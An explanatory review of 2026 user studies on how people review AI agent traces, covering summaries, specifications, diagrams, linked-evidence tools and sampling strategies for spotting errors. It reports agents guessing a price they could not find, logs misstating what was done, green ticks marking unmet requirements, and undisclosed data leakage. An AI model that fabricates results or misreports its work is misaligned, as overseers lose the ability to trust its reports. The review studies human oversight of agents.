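*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how people review agents. It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. The interface shows the agent's plan, a description of every action, short summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

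In the initial study, 12 employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

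The errors were small but changed the result. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items going into the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket held only two. On the aquarium task, the agent guessed the youth price in six runs because it couldn't find the real one. Three participants noticed the guess, but none of them got the right answer.

Participants found the text long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result. One saw that the agent had not used the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The study shows that access to a full trace was not enough to prevent mistakes, but it had no comparison group and the agent made most of the original mistakes, so it doesn't show that a different display would have prevented them.

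### Which kind of summary exposes errors?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three shorter displays:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- A citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with phrases linked to screenshots.
- A specification listed what a correct answer required, with a tick for each requirement the agent had met, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum membership would bring no guests.

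The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand and followed the trace even where it was wrong. If the trace recorded a requirement as met, the specification showed a tick. Twelve people, eight of them from the initial study, judged whether finished answers were correct and could open the full trace at any time.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
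| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The flowchart exposed the fewest errors, and participants' comments suggest why. Six of the 12 accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart with the steps "open the price page, find the youth price, multiply by four" looks the same whether the agent found the price or made it up.

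The differences are less certain than they look. Each percentage for wrong answers is based on 23 judgements, so participants caught nine errors with the flowchart and 15 with the specification. Each display also had its own set of tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder.

A drawback of the specification was that people lost track of how the agent had reached its answer. They turned to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citation summary. Eight participants ranked the displays by how well they would help in checking an answer. On average they put the full trace first, although it came last when all 12 participants ranked the displays by preference.

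### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the final study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Requirements could now be marked as met, contradicted or unknown. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could check anything in a browser, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

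| Result | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 |
| Time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. For example, people caught errors 41 seconds faster with the new interface, and individual times varied by about 62 seconds, which gives a g of about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

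People were moderately faster with the new interface when they caught an error, but only slightly faster overall. The gain in accuracy was too small to matter. The study's percentages and subgroup averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from correct answers, of which people accepted 22 of 24 with the standard trace and all 24 with the new interface.

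The rise in confidence is more worrying. When people missed an error, they were considerably more confident in their wrong judgment with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed, because some of them marked requirements the agent had not met.

With 12 participants, all these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which is consistent with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for misplaced confidence, 0.01 to 1.88, barely excludes zero.

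Reviewers who recognise every fault they read need to review 299 cases to have a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of cases. If they recognise only 13 of every 24 faults, they need to review 552. At 233 seconds per case, the time an answer took with the standard trace, that is about 36 hours of work.

Together, the three studies indicate that a list detailed enough to contain the error is too long for most people to read attentively, while a summary of the process short enough to read can leave the error out. Neither draws attention to what the agent failed to do. On the aquarium task, only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents could ask for a different price. Participants liked the list of assumptions, which was meant to address this problem, but some worried that a short list meant the agent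 had left things out.

### When does a diagram help?

Diagrams may still be a good way to review a run, despite the flowchart's poor result. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Trace2Flow, a system that turns a finished run into a diagram of connected steps. Clicking on a step shows its inputs, settings and outputs. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed some runs through a chat interface alone and others with the diagram as well.

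| Fault in the run | Caught with chat only | Caught with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Agent treated a fictional place on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Relevant and irrelevant articles went to the wrong places | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| No step saved the non-fiction books separately | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent saved old customer reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All | 7 of 23 | 15 of 23 |

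The diagram helped most when the fault was in its structure, such as an arrow leading to the wrong place or a missing branch. It helped least with the fictional place, because the step "check location" was in the right position and only its content was wrong. The aquarium error also had the right step with the wrong content. The studies' comparisons also differed, with Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues comparing a flowchart with other summaries and Wu and colleagues comparing a diagram with no diagram.

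People who had the diagram also answered more questions about the process correctly (82%, against 57%) and recalled more of the agent's steps. Their ratings of their own understanding rose from 3.9 to 4.5 out of 5, so perceived and measured understanding increased together in this study.

The study may exaggerate the diagram's benefit because every run that participants reviewed contained an error, so anything that made them more suspicious would have improved their scores. It could not show whether the diagram would also lead people to reject runs without errors. Participants who judged the runs correctly had mostly compared several sources, such as the prompt, the diagram and the output, instead of relying on the diagram alone.

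### Linking summaries to the evidence

Other researchers have tried to shorten the trace while still letting readers consult the full version. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) first measured how much of a trace a reviewer needs by labelling every step in 96 runs of web-browsing agents. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only three mattered for checking the answer. The rest were failed attempts, scrolling and dead ends.

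The HANSEL system uses a language model to pick out the web pages that an answer depends on. It reopens them as live pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place, so the reviewer can see at once that the agent searched for flats in Highland Park instead of Detroit. HANSEL missed 14% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant.

Two tools reorganise the trace itself. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that separates an agent's reasoning, tool use, timing and files into different views. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which displays the runs of coding agents visually.

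*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses longer research projects. It distinguishes three levels of a run: the goal, the agent's decisions, and its outputs. The levels are linked, so a researcher can trace a surprising finding to the decision behind it and ask whether that decision served the goal. A tree shows which options the agent pursued, rejected or postponed. The runs in the study lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 papers, hypotheses, experiments and other items.

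The table separates what researchers measured from what participants reported. Each pair of figures gives the ordinary interface first.

| System | Participants | Measured accuracy | Participants' own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANSEL | 14 | 75% → 82% of final answers right (not significant) | Ease of checking an answer: 2.4 → 4.4 out of 5 |
| AgentGUI | 8 | 80% → 93% of questions about the trace right (p = 0.031) | Less mental demand, effort and frustration |
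| Atlas | 14 | Not measured | Clarity of the agent's decisions: median 3.8 → 6.0 |

HANSEL is the clearest example of the risk of relying on users' ratings. People rated answers as much easier to check with HANSEL, and those who reached the right answer took 130 seconds with it instead of 168. But when the agent's answer was wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

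The accuracy figures for AgentGUI measure something easier than review. Participants looked up facts about a run, such as which files the agent had produced or how it had spent its time, with guidance on where to look. They never had to decide whether the agent had done the job properly. They answered in 90 seconds on average with AgentGUI, compared with 145 with the ordinary interface. One score of 50% also lowered the ordinary interface's average accuracy; the other seven scores averaged about 84%.

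VibeTrace's test came closer to measuring diagnosis. Participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about following a run, locating errors and finding their causes. Those using VibeTrace got 95% right, compared with 76% for those using the coding tool's ordinary logs. But participants who were asked where the error was knew that there was one, which a reviewer of real work doesn't know.

Suh and colleagues state that their study does not establish that Atlas makes checking more accurate. The study does isolate the effect of presentation quite well, because the ordinary log contained the same rejected and postponed options, though participants often failed to find them there. Six people then used Atlas in their own work for about a week, and one of them used it to find a mistake. The chat summary had suggested that an experiment ran successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had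 never obtained the intended data. This is a single case, but it shows how linking a summary to the underlying steps can help people catch errors.

### Letting software choose what to read

Even a well-organised trace is impractical to read when the run is very long. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed a run in which an agent had to carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper. The agent delegated work 79 times, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 650 hours.

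Transect, which comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, produces a report with a timeline of the main agent's activity. Some of the information, such as the number of tokens used, comes straight from the log. Language models supply the rest by labelling each output with an activity, and every label links to its source. The report showed that writing and reviewing the paper used about three-quarters of the tokens, while only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising".

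Pilditch and colleagues are careful not to conclude that the agent hardly thought up any ideas. Each output could have only one main label, so an idea that came up during debugging might not count, and a missing label is weak evidence that something didn't happen. The labelling model classified each output five times and gave the same label all five times for 82% of them. The labels are therefore fairly repeatable, but a model can make the same mistake five times. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate the method on this one run and do not test whether the report helps people review it.

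A more ambitious approach is to have a model pick out the few decisions that a person should check. Unlike the automated search for a faulty step, this can include defensible decisions in runs that may not have failed. For example, dropping incomplete records from a dataset can be reasonable and still change a study's conclusion. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on this task in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. In one test, the models saw 100 real sessions with coding agents, each only up to the point where the user gave feedback, and had to identify the decision that needed checking and the evidence for it.

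The models found at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34–55% of sessions when given the ordinary trace. When Sun and colleagues organised the trace into a graph that grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed it, the range rose to 37–61%. Even the best model still found none of the right evidence in 39% of sessions.

For three of the models, the average success rate with the ordinary trace fell from 67% in the shortest third of sessions to 42% in the longest third. The graph added about 11 percentage points in the longest sessions, but the models were still least reliable in those sessions, where a reviewer would most want help.

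The test also relies on users' later feedback to identify the decisions that mattered, so a bad decision that no user noticed could not be among its correct answers. In five further examples, a coding agent using the graph-based review disclosed problems that it had not disclosed without the review, including validation data leaking into training. These examples illustrate the method, but they don't show how often it would miss a problem or waste a reviewer's time.

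### A procedure for reviewing many runs

People already review selectively. Of the 14 researchers in the Atlas study, 13 usually skimmed an agent's outputs and concentrated on what looked important. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb. The evidence supports making this selection more systematic:

1. Start with a summary that lists the requirements and the agent's assumptions, not only the steps it took. Add a diagram if the workflow has branches.
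2. Follow the links from the summary to the trace. Check the original evidence for anything that would change the result, including requirements that already have a tick.
3. Read a random sample of whole runs, so that faults between steps have a chance of appearing.
4. Read extra runs that are unusual or that the system decided by a narrow margin.

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours for a six-step workflow. At two minutes a step, the reviewer can check 50 runs. If all 50 are chosen at random, the reviewer has a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects about 6% of runs. If 30 are random and 20 are outliers, the random runs give the same chance only for faults that affect about 10% of runs. But if a fifth of all outliers are faulty, the 20 outliers have a 99% chance of including at least one faulty run.

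The two kinds of reading find different faults. The income of £3,000 would be an outlier. Narrow margins are worth checking because a small error can reverse the decision, as the wrong price did in some of Topaz's assignments. But an agent that refuses southern applicants with ordinary debt ratios may produce neither outliers nor narrow margins. The reviewer should keep the two sets of results separate, because only the random sample can show how common a fault is overall.

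The support for these steps is uneven. In experiments, links to the evidence saved time but didn't consistently help people catch more errors. Arithmetic supports random sampling, but the support for reading outliers and narrow margins comes only from worked examples. None of these studies compared this targeted reading with random reading for the same amount of time, or tested the four steps together.

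The experiments were also much smaller than the problem, with each participant reviewing between two and ten runs or extracts rather than hundreds. Researchers wrote the summaries in the specification studies, whereas a language model's summaries would add errors of their own. Reviewers' attention may also fade. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what their assistant produced. A team that adopts the procedure could measure this by mixing runs with known faults into the random sample and comparing how many its reviewers catch early and late in the day.
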